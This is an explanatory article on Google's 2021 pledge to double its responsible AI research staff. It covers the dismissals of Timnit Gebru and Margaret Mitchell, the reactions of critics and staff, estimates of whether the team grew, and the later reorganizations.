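# Google's 2021 pledge to double its responsible AI research staff

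## What did Google promise in May 2021, and what led to it?

On 11 May 2021, Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering at Google, said that new hires would double her responsible AI team to 200 researchers in the coming years. She added that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, had committed to increasing the operating budget of a team that checks code and products for discrimination and other harms.

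"Responsible AI" is Google's name for research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from harming people. Croak had run this work within Google Research, the company's general research division, for less than three months. Her Responsible AI organization included a much smaller group, the Ethical AI team, which studied the social effects of AI. Both of that team's leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had recently left Google in disputed circumstances, and their departures are essential to understanding the pledge.

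### The Ethical AI team

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a long article in *Wired*, traces the team to late 2017, when Mitchell formed a small group for "ethical AI research". Gebru joined her as co-leader in September 2018. Gebru had just published, with Joy Buolamwini of MIT, evidence that commercial software for detecting gender in photographs was nearly perfect on white men but highly inaccurate on Black women. Around that time, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles, seven rules for its own use of AI.

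The team's main job was research, but Mitchell also wanted it to change products. Gmail's Smart Reply feature, which suggests short answers to emails, defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A team member spoke quietly with an engineer on the project, and after more conversations Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. In January 2019, Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, short documents that record where an algorithm gives accurate results and where it is likely to fail. Google's cloud division adopted them. The team also helped persuade Google to sell face recognition only to vetted media customers, and only for identifying public figures, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use.

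In all of these cases the team succeeded through persuasion. Mitchell sometimes wrote code for product teams herself, because Google did not regularly assign engineers to this kind of work. According to Simonite, the team was more independent of the company's business priorities than Google's other groups working on AI safeguards.

### The paper and Gebru's departure

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met, without inviting their team, to discuss the future of large language models, which learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then produce text. Google already used its language model BERT in its search engine. Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the two began a paper with Mitchell, three other members of the Ethical AI team and one of Bender's graduate students. They called it "On the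 Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?"

The paper contained no new experiments. It drew on earlier studies to set out four risks, which MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarized from a draft:

- Training costs a great deal of money and electricity. The authors cited an estimate that one training method would emit about as much carbon dioxide as five average American cars do in their lifetimes.
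- Models learn from internet text in such quantities that nobody can check it properly. Racist and sexist language gets in, and communities with little presence online barely register.
- Work on ever larger models draws effort away from models that might achieve understanding, or that do well with smaller and more carefully chosen data.
- Fluent text fools people. Someone could use it to spread misinformation, and honest errors can do harm too: in 2017 a Facebook mistranslation of a Palestinian man's "good morning" led to his arrest.

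Google's researchers must get their papers approved through an internal process called research review before publication. In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive two levels above Gebru, gave her about a week to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, then read her a list of objections that Kacholia had told him not to send. Gebru said the objections were that the paper handled topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that the list included no specific edits. She sent a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper.

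Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, which Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors shared the draft one day before the conference deadline, although review takes two weeks, and that they ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru had written to colleagues that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for feedback and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began writing.

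These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Showing a draft to colleagues is not the same as submitting it for formal review, and Dean acknowledged in his email that the paper had received approval before it went to the conference. He disputed whether that approval should have come before the reviewers' feedback. His complaint about missing literature is a weaker reason for withdrawing the paper. The draft had 128 references, and Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review, as MIT Technology Review reported. The conference later accepted the paper.

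On 1 December Gebru told Kacholia that she would remove her own name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise she would leave after taking time to prepare her team. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain, the AI laboratory that housed her team. She accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told her colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, saying they made no difference. Kacholia refused the conditions the next evening. She said that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, and cited the message to the mailing list as behavior unfit for a Google manager.

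Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that it accepted her resignation. Nobody disputes that she had offered to leave on certain conditions and at a later date, or that Google then ended her employment at once. They disagree about whether such an offer counts as resigning. Kacholia's email somewhat weakens Google's account because it gave misconduct as a reason for speeding up her departure, which a company merely accepting a resignation would not need to do.

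### Croak's appointment and Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell stayed on and criticized Google publicly. She also wrote a script to search her corporate email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources inside the company. In January, Google locked her out of its systems and began reviewing her conduct.

She was still locked out on 18 February 2021, when Google announced its Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise, with Croak in charge. Grant and Bass (2021) reported for Bloomberg, in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, that the center combined the Ethical AI team with other groups working on fairness in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and with engineers who built fairness products. Accounts differ on how many teams Google merged. Kacholia no longer oversaw these researchers. Google later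 renamed the center Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology.

That Friday, Dean told staff that the company had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, but Google did not release the findings. Dean apologized for not having handled the matter "with more sensitivity" and announced that the pay of vice presidents and above would depend partly on diversity goals, that Google would streamline its process for publishing research, and that sensitive departures would follow new procedures. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported this news and noted that Mitchell was still an employee at the time.

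Within hours, Google had fired Mitchell. It said in a statement, published in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), that a review had confirmed multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration" of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell saw the firing as retaliation. Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) quoted her tweet that Gebru's firing had traumatized the whole team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". Her lawyers said in a press release that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The two sides agree that she ran a search but disagree about what she took and why, and Google has published no evidence that would let an outsider decide.

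Google placed the Ethical AI team under a new executive, Croak, before it fired Mitchell, the team's remaining leader. AFP also put the dismissal a day after the appointment, although the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on the pledge reads as though Google chose Croak after firing Mitchell.

### Who Croak is

Croak, an engineer, spent three decades at Bell Labs and AT&T before joining Google in 2014. She holds more than 200 patents, many for technology that carries phone calls over the internet. At Google she had worked on keeping the company's services reliable and on bringing public Wi-Fi to India's railways. Axios pointed out that none of this related directly to ethical AI. Her doctorate, however, was in social psychology and quantitative analysis, with a dissertation on the social factors behind altruistic behavior and bias between groups.

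Croak was already familiar with the dispute. She sat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, an internal panel that Google created after the Maven protests. When Gebru mentioned the language model paper to her in 2020, Croak said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy, which Gebru never had the chance to send. Grant and Bass reported that a few days after Gebru's exit, Croak moderated a meeting where researchers and members of the Black Googlers Network faced Dean and Kacholia. In her new post, Croak reported to Dean, who had publicly defended the rejection of the paper and remained at the top of the reporting line.

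Google presented Croak's aims in *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google*, an interview by one of its program managers, Hejazi Moghadam (2021). She wanted researchers and engineers to design frameworks, software and working practices that would let Google say its systems behaved responsibly. She promised to support both pure and applied research and said the results should reach people outside Google. She also said the field was young and in conflict over whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and hoped people could have the conversation "in a more diplomatic way". In May she called the departures a tragedy and said she had taken the job because she thought she could bring some stability.

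### The terms of the pledge

Croak made the pledge at the *Journal*'s Future of Everything Festival, where the columnist Joanna Stern interviewed her. The newspaper's report is available in a licensed reprint, Kanebridge News' *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*. It quotes Croak on several subjects but only paraphrases the two commitments, so its wording is limited evidence of exactly what she promised.

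Google's first commitment was to double the team "in the coming years", with hires bringing it to 200 researchers. That implies a team of about 100 in May 2021, but Google published no starting figure. It is also unclear whom the target covered, since Croak's organization employed engineers as well as researchers. The word "hires" suggests recruitment, but nothing in the report rules out counting transfers of existing staff, like those Google made in February.

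The second commitment was about money. The *Journal* wrote that Pichai would raise the budget of "a team" that evaluates code and products, but it is uncertain which team this was. Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021) took it to mean Croak's group. That is probably right, since she described her team as doing this sort of checking, but Google had other groups working on AI safeguards.

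Croak's pledge included no deadline, no budget figure and no arrangement for reporting progress. When Tech Brew asked about the budget that week, a Google representative said the company had no more details to share. A year later, Google again declined to give a timeline or any numbers, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022). Almost any budget increase would have kept the funding promise, and without a deadline, outsiders could not say at any point that Google had broken its promise to double the staff.

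Croak justified the spending on commercial grounds. She said developing AI responsibly was "fundamental to the good of the business" and that failing to do so "severely damages the brand". She gave an example from health, one of the team's planned areas of focus. The team had recently helped with an algorithm that detects abnormal heart rhythms when a user places a fingertip on an Android phone. In testing, readings for darker-skinned people showed more variability and errors, which Google had to address before release. Work of this kind makes a product better and easier to sell, whereas the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google had questioned whether the company should be building ever larger language models at all.

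The *Journal* did not name the heart product. The closest match is a Google Fit feature that Patel (2021), in *Take a pulse on health and wellness with your phone*, announced that February. It estimates heart rate from color changes in a fingertip held against the camera, and its algorithm has to account for skin tone. But it does not detect abnormal rhythms, so either Croak or the reporter described it loosely, or Croak meant another product. If it is the same one, the problem seems to have been solved. Bae, Borac and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective validation of smartphone-based heart rate and respiratory rate measurement algorithms*, tested the method on 95 people and recruited extra participants with the darkest skin. The average error was 1.8% for them, 1.3% for people with tan or brown skin and 1.8% for those with lighter skin, with no significant difference between the groups.

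## How did researchers and Google's own staff receive the pledge?

Few people commented publicly on the pledge itself, and most of those who did were hostile. Tech Brew collected reactions that week from an outside expert, an engineer on the Ethical AI team and Twitter users. A much larger protest against Google, most of which began before Croak made the pledge, was about how the company had treated Gebru and Mitchell.

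### The objection to doubling the team

Meredith Whittaker, an outside expert who had helped organize the 2018 employee walkout at Google and cofounded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thought the announcement looked like a desperate move by a company unsure how to carry on as usual while criticism of its technology grew. She said Google was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated". Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the Ethical AI team, said executives had shown that they valued "control and loyalty" over real contributions to AI ethics, and that adding jobs under those conditions was "nothing but posturing". One team member wrote on Twitter that the plan was news even to her.

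"Decimated" is a fair word for the Ethical AI team, which had only about ten people left after losing both its leaders. It is less accurate for the Responsible AI organization, which Croak had promised to double and which was roughly ten times as large, though the critics' case didn't depend on the numbers.

Critics argued that research on the harms of AI can only restrain a company if researchers are free to reach conclusions the company dislikes. Google's managers could block a paper and dismiss a researcher who objected, and they had just done both with Gebru. New recruits would work under the same managers and, knowing what had happened to her, would have good reason to pick safer topics. Whittaker expected Google to hire people "willing to accept a title of AI ethics researcher" without asking questions that might threaten profits. The team could therefore double in size and produce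 no more critical research than before, while Google took credit for employing 200 ethics researchers. Critics call this ethics washing, meaning ethics work that improves a company's image without changing what it does.

The Ethical AI team had made much the same point five months earlier. In a letter that the researcher Alex Hanna sent to Pichai and other executives in December, the team wrote that its research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests" (Fortune, 2020).

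Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, published in April 2021, gave evidence that Google's control over research went beyond one paper. It described a study that Gebru had proposed the previous spring, which would use data released by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, to test whether Waymo's technology detected pedestrians equally well regardless of skin tone. Google's lawyers told the researchers to talk to Waymo first, and Waymo's staff asked why they were interested in skin color and what they planned to do with the results. After months of this, the study went ahead, but Waymo kept the right to decide whether the researchers could publish it. Bloomberg also reported that one of Dean's memos in February had given the legal department a permanent role in reviewing sensitive research.

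The objection is strongest for research meant for publication. Croak's staff also tested products before release, and someone who finds that a heart-rhythm algorithm makes more errors on darker skin can get it fixed without publishing the finding. Doubling the number of people who do this testing could prevent harm, even if none of them felt free to criticize Google in public. Whittaker's claim about the sort of people Google wanted was also a prediction, since the company had not yet hired them.

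### Google's replies

Tech Brew asked Google whether it was putting appearances ahead of changing its business practices. A representative replied with part of an earlier statement that Google had "recently pulled together 10 teams" under Croak to strengthen and keep expanding the work. A spokesman had similarly told Bloomberg in April that Google had "hundreds of people working on responsible AI", that they had produced more than 200 publications in the past year, and that the company was still expanding the work.

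Whittaker and Baker doubted that Google's researchers could publish unwelcome findings and keep their jobs. Neither reply addressed this objection, which was not about how much research Google did or how well it organized that research.

Google's changes to research review were more relevant. Dean told staff in February that the process had too many intersecting parts and did not always make clear which research counted as "sensitive". He promised a single process that would spell out the steps and who was accountable for each. Bloomberg (2021) noted that he left open whether the ethics researchers could critically examine technologies used in Google's commercial products. Google later wrote in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had revised the process "to increase consistency and transparency".

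Clearer rules would have helped in Gebru's case, since several researchers told Bloomberg that Google enforced its review deadline unevenly at the time. But a manager can follow clear rules and still reject a paper for its conclusions.

The subject came up again a week after the pledge, when Google presented LaMDA, a new conversational language model, at its annual developer conference. The Verge's *Google made AI language the centerpiece of I/O* reported that Dean, in an interview with CNET, acknowledged a real "reputational hit" from the firings but said Google had to "move past" them. He also said the company was "not shy of criticism of our own products", as long as critics stuck to facts, treated the broad range of Google's work appropriately and also tried to address some of the problems. That is a large condition, and it resembles his complaint about the research missing from Gebru's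 paper.

Gebru responded to the conference's LaMDA presentation by tweeting, "This is what is called ethics washing". She wasn't talking about the hiring plan, though the complaint was similar. Whittaker argued that Google spends months preparing such announcements and so must already have been planning this one when it forced Gebru out, which is plausible but unproven. Emily Bender, Gebru's coauthor, said that if Google really were confronting the risks described in their paper, it had deliberately deprived itself of two people who understood them.

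### Protests already under way

By late March, nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 other people had signed an open letter protesting Gebru's departure, according to *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN report carried by the local television station KTVZ. That month, Google Walkout, the employee group behind the 2018 protest, asked academics and job-seekers to boycott the company and urged legislators to strengthen whistleblower protections, The New Republic reported.

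In early March, a little over a week after Google fired Mitchell, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) suspended the company's sponsorship. FAccT, a leading AI ethics conference, had just accepted the paper at the center of the dispute. Google had sponsored the conference every year since it began in 2018. In VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*, Michael Ekstrand, who co-chaired sponsorship, said that keeping Google as a sponsor in 2021 "would not be in the best interests of the community". The conference was hardly neutral, since Gebru had cofounded it and Mitchell was one of its program chairs that year, although Ekstrand told CNN that Gebru had no part in the decision. The suspension was also narrow, since DeepMind, another Alphabet company, was a sponsor too, and the organizers left their policy for 2022 open.

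Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Ontario who studies the social effects of AI, applied for a Google research grant in November 2020. He told CNN he applied because Google seemed to be building a potentially "industry-leading ethical AI team". On 10 March Google offered him $60,000 to study how companies use AI that detects emotions. He turned it down in solidarity with Gebru, Mitchell and their teammates, and wrote that he might work with Google Research again once its leaders had addressed the harm they had caused. A Google spokesperson said the company had awarded more than 6,500 grants over 15 years and Stark was the first person to refuse one. Stark pointed out that many researchers could not afford to do the same; his department had enough money without the grant.

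A few others joined him. Vijay Chidambaram, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he would no longer accept its money. Two academics stayed away from a Google robotics workshop.

The last of these protests came on 10 May, the day before the pledge. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support underrepresented researchers in the field, announced that they were ending their sponsorship relationship with Google. They condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell, and the recruiter April Christina Curley. They urged the company to allow research critical of its products and invited its leaders to a meeting. The *Wall Street Journal* mentioned the statement in its report on the pledge, but the groups wrote it before Croak announced the pledge, and there is no public evidence that Google timed her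 announcement to answer them.

The protest was limited. The International Conference on Machine Learning, a much larger event than FAccT, told CNN that it was still open to sponsorship from Google. The refusals cost the company almost nothing and mostly saved it money, but they mattered more for recruitment. Google would have to hire another hundred or so researchers from a field in which some people no longer wanted its grants, and Tech Brew reported that job candidates had already turned down interviews.

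### Croak and the Ethical AI team

Criticism of Croak also began before the pledge, when Google appointed her in February. Gebru told VentureBeat that she had admired Croak and confided in her, and that it was "incredibly hurtful to see her legitimizing" what Dean and his subordinates had done (*Google's new AI ethics lead calls for more diplomatic conversation*). On Twitter, Gebru accused Google of trying to "neutralize one Black woman with another", the Taipei Times reported. Hanna called the appointment "a betrayal" because Google had arranged it behind the team's back and without addressing its demands. Croak told staff that she respected Gebru and that what had happened to her was unfortunate, according to a Reuters story in Peoples Gazette, *Google crisis continues as employee calls new executive appointment ‘betrayal’* (2021).

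Other critics objected to Croak's earlier patents for surveillance technology. Google's announcement of her appointment had given only her internet-calling patents as an example.

In June 2021, after the pledge, Shirin Ghaffary of the technology site Recode reported that about ten people remained on the Ethical AI team and that Google had not replaced either of its leaders. Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru, had resigned in April and was going to Apple. The researchers took turns running the weekly meeting and asked their former bosses for advice. They chose two colleagues to keep other parts of Google informed about their work, which had been a key part of Mitchell's job. Some newer members did not know whom to ask about their salaries or how to get access to internal research tools.

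Mitchell told Ghaffary that the people who connected the team's research to Google's products were gone. Their absence hurt the team's work as well as its morale, because the team had always depended on persuading product groups to listen. Ghaffary suggested that the team might have helped with a dermatology app Google announced in May, whose test data included far too few images of darker skin. Nobody can know whether the team would have caught the problem or whether the app's developers would have listened.

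Google had met one of the team's demands by restructuring the research organization. By June it had not acted on several others:

- a public commitment to academic freedom
- a clearer explanation of research review
- an apology to Gebru and Mitchell
- an offer to give both of them their jobs back, which Gebru said she would refuse

Even the restructuring caused resentment. One anonymous researcher said Croak had invited the team to help draft a charter and promised it a say in its own management, then "disappeared for a month or two" and returned with the new organization already formed. Team members learned about the restructuring from a Bloomberg article. Croak told them there had been a miscommunication.

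Opinions of her were mixed. Several researchers said she had acknowledged the team's pain and presented herself as an ally, and she continued to ask for its views. Several sources also said she had made empty promises and was too senior to be involved in the team's daily work. Others accepted that she meant well but doubted that she had the power to change how Google treated critical research. She was under Dean in the reporting line, which gave them some reason for doubt.

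Some members of the team were thinking of leaving. Hanna told Ghaffary that unless conditions changed, she did not see "much of a path forward for ethics at Google". She and Baker left the following February to join the research institute Gebru had founded, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022).

Almost all of these accounts come from the Ethical AI team, a small part of Croak's organization. Bloomberg found in April that some of Google's other responsible AI researchers were more optimistic about their prospects there, but they declined to be quoted. The views of most people Croak managed are therefore largely unknown.

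One employee elsewhere in Google's research division explained to Ghaffary why some critics stayed. This person and their colleagues strongly disapproved of how Google had forced Gebru out, but they thought the company was so powerful, and so far ahead in AI, that it would be "irresponsible for no one who cares about ethics to be here," as the employee put it. Someone could believe that and still agree with Baker that the pledge was posturing.

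## Did the team double?

Google has never published a headcount for Croak's team, so outsiders can't be certain whether it doubled. Public figures suggest that the team grew substantially in the year after the pledge but probably still had fewer than 200 people in spring 2022.

The most useful number comes from Jana (2022), in *Lift as you lead*, a post on Google's blog that profiled Croak and another manager, Jen Gennai. Gennai ran the Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed projects against the AI Principles and was not part of Croak's organization. Jana, who worked for Gennai, wrote that the two teams together had more than 200 people. The other figures count different things:

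| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | "hundreds of people" | Everyone at Google working on responsible AI | Bloomberg |
| May 2021 | 200 researchers, up from an implied 100 | Croak's team; 200 was the target | Kanebridge News |
| June 2021 | About 10 | The Ethical AI team, a small part of Croak's organization | Recode |
| Late 2021 | "growing to 200 experts" | Croak's team; 200 was still the target | Google |
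| Late 2021 | "hundreds of Google employees" | Staff in dozens of teams who helped apply the AI Principles | Google |
| March 2022 | "more than 200 people" | Croak's and Gennai's teams combined | Jana |

A Google spokesman gave the April 2021 figure a month before the pledge, so it can't show that Google kept the pledge, but it raises doubt about the team's starting size. Bloomberg wrote in the same article that Croak was in charge of most of the people at Google who focused on the responsible use of AI. If there were at least 200 of them, she already managed more than 100 when she promised to double the team. The spokesman may have counted a broader group, though. Google's "hundreds" in late 2021 included specialists in privacy, public policy, and trust and safety, few of whom could have worked for Croak.

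Even a doubled team would have been a small part of Google's research division. Dean oversaw more than 3,000 employees in April 2021, so a team of 100 was about 3% of his staff and a team of 200 would have been 6 or 7%.

### An estimate for March 2022

Gennai's team had about 30 people in January 2024, when Google split it up. If Gennai's team was the same size in March 2022, Croak's team had at least about 170 people then, about 70% more than the 100 it had ten months earlier.

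A different guess about the size of Gennai's team doesn't change the result much. If she had 50 people, Croak still had at least 150. Gennai would have needed about 100 people, more than three times as many as she had in 2024, for Croak's team not to have grown. Google wrote in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) that it had expanded Responsible Innovation that year. Gennai may therefore have had fewer people in March than in December, which would raise the estimate for Croak's team. Gennai's team could also have shrunk during 2023, which would lower it.

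"More than 200" has no upper limit, so if the two teams had 230 people between them, Croak could have reached her target already. But Google refused to give any numbers three months later, even though reaching the target would have been good news to share. The refusal is only weak evidence that she had not reached it, since companies often refuse to give numbers.

The count may also have included people who weren't researchers. Croak promised 200 researchers, but Google's 2021 report changed this to "experts", and Jana counted "people". *Responsible AI for Generative Models* (Meier-Hellstern, 2023), a slide deck by a director in Croak's organization, lists product managers, program managers and user experience staff alongside the researchers, as well as groups for human-computer interaction and for using AI for social good. A team of 170 with that mix would have had far fewer than 170 people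 studying AI ethics. The original 100 may have included the same mix, in which case the growth rate would still be about right, but the number of researchers would be too high.

None of the figures separates new hires from people who transferred from elsewhere in Google. A transfer can help the receiving team, but it doesn't increase the company's total effort if the person was already doing the same work under another manager.

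### Which teams Croak's organization included

Google has described the organization inconsistently. The company told Tech Brew in May 2021 that it had brought 10 teams together under Croak. Tulsee Doshi, the organization's head of product, told Tech Brew a year later that the number was five or six. In its 2021 progress report, Google wrote of "dozens of research and technical teams".

They may have been counting at different levels, since a large team can contain several small ones. If Croak started with about 100 people, even two dozen teams would have averaged only about four members each, so "dozens" makes more sense as a count of small working groups than of departments.

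The scope of Croak's organization also changed. Doshi said that the accessibility team had moved to another part of Google, which the company calls its "core" business. Researchers who worked on fairness in particular fields, such as image recognition, remained outside the organization, as did some product, legal and policy teams. Google could change Croak's headcount by moving teams into or out of the organization, without hiring or losing anyone.

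### The follow-up in June 2022

Tech Brew returned to the pledge about a year after Croak made it. Google would not say how many people it had added or how much it had spent. Croak said in a statement that the company was "continuing to grow our teams working on Responsible AI" and increasing its overall investment in the area. The statement does not show whether the staff had doubled, since hiring one person would count as growth.

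Alex Hanna, who had left the Ethical AI team in February, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened." She said she and her colleagues had been skeptical from the start and that the plan seemed more like marketing than reality.

Hanna and the estimate for March could both be right, because a team that grows from 100 to 170 has not doubled. It is harder to explain why former team members told Tech Brew that they had seen little progress, since they ought to have noticed growth of 70%. Perhaps most of the growth took place in parts of the organization far from the small Ethical AI team, or came from transfers that didn't feel like growth. Or perhaps the starting figure of 100 was too low, and the team grew by much less than 70%. The public record doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

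Doshi was more positive, though the benefits she described came from the 2021 reorganization. She said that having one set of leaders had given the teams a clearer mission, more visibility to senior management and better communication with each other. Her example was model cards, which document algorithms, and data cards, which document datasets. The organization was building tools to automate more of the work of producing both across Google.

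Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer in the organization, also thought Google was "heading in the right direction", although he said the company had just placed him on paid leave. Dylan Baker, who had left with Hanna, thought staff and money were irrelevant, saying Google could still fire the whole team tomorrow, whatever its budget.

There is no budget figure to check. Croak's statement about increasing investment is the closest Google came to reporting on Pichai's promise. In February 2025, Google wrote in *Responsible AI* that it was "investing more than ever" in AI research and products and in AI safety. That covers the whole company, so it could be true even if Google had cut the budget of the team Croak was talking about in 2021. Nothing public shows whether Google kept this promise.

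### Reviews and papers instead of headcounts

Google's 2022 annual report on responsible AI gives no headcount for the team, though it would have been an obvious place to announce that the team had reached 200 people. Later reports measure the work in other ways. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) says the company more than doubled its AI Principles reviews, to over 500 in a year. Its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which specialists tried to make Google's AI systems misbehave.

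Research papers should be a better guide to the size of a research team, and Google has published several totals:

- more than 200 in the year to April 2021, according to its spokesman
- more than 500 on "responsible innovation" between 2018 and late 2021
- 166 in 2022
- more than 200 since 2012, in an online database that it described at the end of 2023
- more than 300 since 2012, in Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024)
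- more than 300, with no period given, in Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025)

The totals can't all be for the same kind of paper, since Google could hardly have published 500 papers between 2018 and 2021 and only a little over 200 between 2012 and 2023. The annual figures fell from over 200 to 166 just as the team was supposed to be growing, but that may not reflect a real decline.

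The database has a similar problem. In early 2022, Google wrote that it had put together a public collection of more than 200 responsible AI papers. Adding the 166 papers from that year should have brought the total to around 350, but nearly two years later Google still described it as "more than 200". Either many of those papers were never added or Google didn't update the description. The totals also cover work from across Google, so even consistent figures would be weak evidence about Croak's team alone.

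### Changes to research review

Google had also promised to fix its research review, and said in its 2021 progress report that it had made the review more consistent. But when Tech Brew asked in June 2022 whether it had made any changes, the company declined to say.

Google claimed to have reduced inconsistency between reviewers, but Hanna called the process "arbitrary" and said the response to a paper could vary greatly depending on who reviewed it. She said Croak had encouraged the researchers to carry on with their work, but that getting approval to publish was still arduous and the problem behind Gebru's departure "never really got resolved". Hanna left only a few months after Google published its report, so she may have seen little of the new process.

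Researchers also faced pressure unrelated to procedure. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Dean had told the AI ethics researchers to offer solutions when they raised problems. Google said he expected them only to discuss existing solutions, not to invent new ones. That is reasonable to ask of many papers, but it would seriously restrict a paper arguing that a problem has no good solution.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, describes a similar, later case. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist who left Google in February 2023, had co-authored a paper in late 2022 arguing that it is mathematically impossible for large AI models to be both robust and private. He said the company questioned his participation in the research under Google's name. He offered to list only his academic position, which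 spared him from defending the work internally. This is one researcher's account of one dispute, but it suggests that Google's concern about critical papers outlasted the changes of 2021.

### Whether product teams had to consult the group

Croak's organization was part of Google Research, separate from the divisions that ran Search, advertising and YouTube. Lemoine told Tech Brew that those divisions were "in no way, shape, or form" required to get ethics reviews from his group. Its staff had to persuade them that ethics would improve a product, and if the staff failed, the product went ahead without them. He said a few teams, such as YouTube and Safe Search, did ask for help because they heard from customers when something went wrong. Baker also said that product teams had little incentive to change anything for ethical reasons.

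Voluntary cooperation produced results. Researchers at Google Translate asked for a review of a new dataset for measuring gender errors. Gennai's reviewers recommended publishing a data card, and a designer on Croak's team helped make it. Google reported that translation models that used surrounding sentences made 67% fewer gender errors than models that translated one sentence at a time. Croak's organization also worked with the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk to introduce his ten-point skin tone scale, which Google then used in Image Search, Photos and its Pixel 7 phone.

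In June 2022 the organization introduced a long questionnaire that lets product teams check how well their models follow responsible AI practices and shows them how to improve. It could reach many more teams than the staff could visit in person, though a team that didn't want advice could presumably ignore it.

Gennai's AI Principles reviews were a separate process, and some were mandatory. In 2021 the Advanced Technology Review Council, the executive panel on which Croak had sat, decided that Google should not launch any large language model without a full review. Insurance Journal reported in 2023 that research on sensitive subjects, such as biometrics or children, also had to go through Gennai's team, and that Google Cloud reviewed its own products and customer deals. Two employees said that, apart from these cases and research papers, ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary.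 Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* had made a similar but milder point, that product teams followed responsible practices "even if not in formal reviews".

By the end of 2023, Google's stated rules were broader. The company wrote that it now reviewed, under its AI Principles, all generative AI projects, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content.

### Bloomberg's report of April 2023

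A mandatory review does not necessarily stop a launch, as Google's chatbot Bard showed. In 2022 the review council twice considered LaMDA, Google's conversational model, and put testing and safeguards ahead of a quick release. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in December Google's leaders declared a "code red" and began adding generative AI to the company's main products.

Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google employees and saw internal documents. According to Insurance Journal's reprint of the article, the employees called the ethics group Google had promised to strengthen "disempowered and demoralized". They said managers had told staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products not to get in the way of the generative AI tools or try to kill them. One former employee who asked to work on fairness said managers called it a distraction from "real work" and that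 it hurt their performance review.

The most detailed evidence concerned Gennai's team. At a December meeting, she said that products still had to score 100% on child safety before launch but that 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness. In March 2023 her reviewers concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said she overruled them. Gennai said that she added to their list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards. The two accounts differ over who made the decision, but in both, Bard launched despite the reviewers' objections.

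The evidence about Croak's own team is weaker, consisting mostly of general descriptions by people Bloomberg did not name, some of whom had already left. Others at Google told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Still, the complaints fit what Lemoine had described a year earlier, before the rush to compete with ChatGPT, and a group that depends on persuading product teams has less influence when those teams are in a hurry.

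Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. A spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said the company was "continuing to invest in the teams" that applied its AI Principles, but he gave no headcount. The responsible AI team had lost at least three people in January, including its head of governance and programs, when Google and its parent company cut about 12,000 jobs. If the team still had around 170 people, three departures would have reduced it by less than 2%.

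## Where did the responsible AI teams go afterwards?

Google reorganized its AI ethics staff repeatedly between 2023 and 2026. The moves involved at least three groups: Croak's Responsible AI organization, Gennai's Responsible Innovation team, and a responsibility unit inside Google DeepMind. All three have similar names in press reports, so readers can easily mistake a change in one of the other two for a change in the team Croak had promised to double.

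### The merger of April 2023

In April 2023 Pichai merged Google Brain, then part of Google Research, with DeepMind, Alphabet's laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of DeepMind, ran the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, which later built the Gemini models. Croak's organization stayed in Google Research. Fortune (2023) reported that Pichai told staff Google Research would keep working on responsible AI, along with subjects such as privacy, quantum computing and health. James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, took over the division, replacing Dean above Croak.

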